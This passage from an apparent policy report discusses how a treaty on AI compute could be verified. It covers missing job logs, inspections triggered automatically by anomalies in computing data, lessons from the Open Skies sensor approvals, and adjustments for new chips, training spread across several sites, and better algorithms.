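When a record is missing, the burden should fall on whoever was responsible for keeping it, which for the job log is the operator. The verifier owns the power meters, so if one fails without any sign of tampering, nobody should record a violation. But the operator might have caused the fault without leaving a trace, so the specimen list should treat the missing hours as unexplained.

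Missing data alone should not prove a breach, because honest operators lose files too. The amount missing still matters. If the operator loses one week of logs for the 60,000 customer accelerators, and no other signal covers that week, it could have hidden at most about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of work at 40% utilisation. Four such weeks would exceed half the threshold. The commission should then record that it cannot confirm compliance, and the agreement should attach consequences nearly as serious as those for a breach. If those consequences were much milder, an operator about to be caught would benefit from destroying its records.

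### Inspections that no government has to request

Under many treaties, an inspection of a suspected violation begins only when one state accuses another. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states have often failed to request such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. They base their proposals partly on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. For AI, they want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

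This would also protect sources. If every alarm of a certain size leads to a visit, a visit does not suggest that the verifier has an informant.

False alarms would also trigger inspections. Even the day-long power trigger in the specimen list could produce about two false inquiries a year at a site with six halls, or about 1,000 unnecessary inspections a year if an agreement covered 500 such sites. By comparison, Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the International Atomic Energy Agency's total at around 3,000 verification activities a year. They leave calibrating the triggers for later work, although the proposal depends on it.

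An operator could also set off alarms on purpose, to exhaust the inspectors or teach them to ignore the monitor. And if each visit disrupted the site, even an honest operator would soon press for less sensitive triggers.

The best compromise may be for the data to trigger a query first. If the operator did not give a satisfactory explanation within three days, and the job log did not settle the matter, an inspection would follow without a vote or an accusation. Most false alarms would end with an exchange of messages. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as satisfactory, and the secretariat's engineers are better placed to do that than diplomats.

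### How Open Skies approved new sensors

A list that works when the parties sign it will eventually become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held up since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. The Open Skies Treaty shows how an agreement can accommodate new technology, and how the procedure for doing so can go wrong.

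The treaty limits how much detail each kind of sensor may show. Ordinary and video cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared devices and three metres for radar. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members. A country that wants to replace or add a sensor must give 90 days' notice, and any member may take part in testing it before its first use. The commission decides whether to allow entirely new kinds of sensor or better performance.

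A limit on performance still applies when the equipment changes. Members could move from film to digital cameras under the same 30-centimetre rule, and one Russian aircraft passed its tests with digital equipment in 2014, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). The centre, which supports arms control, argued that the change added no real capability.

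When Russia announced plans for a new digital sensor in February 2016, Pentagon officials and members of Congress warned that it would give Russia an advantage (Air Force Times, *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights*, 2018). The Open Skies Treaty's members approved the sensor that year for two types of Russian aircraft. In September 2018, Russia presented the same sensor on a third aircraft, the Tu-214. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that 23 countries took part in the tests and only the United States refused to sign, without explanation. Approval had to be unanimous, so the refusal blocked it. Eight days later the United States changed its mind, after what an official described as an extensive review.

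The treaty had a more serious deadlock that year. BITS (2018), a paper from a Berlin research centre, reports that Georgia rejected any plan for the year's flights that included a Russian flight over its territory. No treaty flights took place in 2018, even though the treaty's default is to continue the previous year's quotas if members cannot agree within three weeks. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992).

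An AI agreement could keep the Open Skies tests and tighten the rules around them. It would specify what a power meter has to detect, and both sides would test any new type of meter. A party that refused approval would have to give technical reasons by a deadline, and the old meter would stay in use until the new one passed.

### New chips, several sites and better algorithms

New accelerators affect several entries at once. If the operator installs chips that are three times as fast, about 2,600 of them could do 10^26 FLOP in a year, compared with 7,900 of the current ones. Any limit in chip-hours would then be three times too high, and the reference recordings would no longer apply. The operator should give notice before it installs the chips, because 10,000 of them could do 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP during a 90-day approval period. Until the parties approve new recordings, all the new chips' time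 should count as unexplained.

Training across several sites exposes a different weakness. Early in 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that developers were already trying this, although distance made it inefficient. Google had trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, and Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion to connect its sites with fibre-optic cables. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought governments could still keep track of such training, because only about a dozen companies owned enough chips and laying the cables requires large construction projects. The article cautioned that reinforcement learning might weaken this argument because it needs less communication.

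An amendment can add the cables between sites to the list and set a single nationwide allowance for unexplained work. If each site had its own allowance of 3,000 accelerators, three sites could together do 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year without any of them exceeding its limit.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they weaken the rule without changing any signal. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 today. Baker suggests updating such thresholds so that they still cover high-risk development.

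A government that benefits from the old threshold can block a change, so the agreement should include a schedule for lowering it. For example, the threshold could fall every January at a rate based on agreed measurements of algorithmic progress, unless both governments decide otherwise. Progress is hard to measure, and a falling threshold would cover smaller companies each year, so the governments would need a way to pause the schedule.

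The signals have to improve as the threshold falls. Once the threshold had fallen for two years, a hidden run could reach it in a year on about 110 servers. The specimen list's trigger requires at least two of its 75 recorders to be on those servers, and the chance of that is only about 30%. Raising the chance to 99% would take around 450 recorders. Alternatively, the inspectors could move the 75 recorders to a new random selection of servers every month, which would give them about a 99% chance of catching the run at some point in the year.
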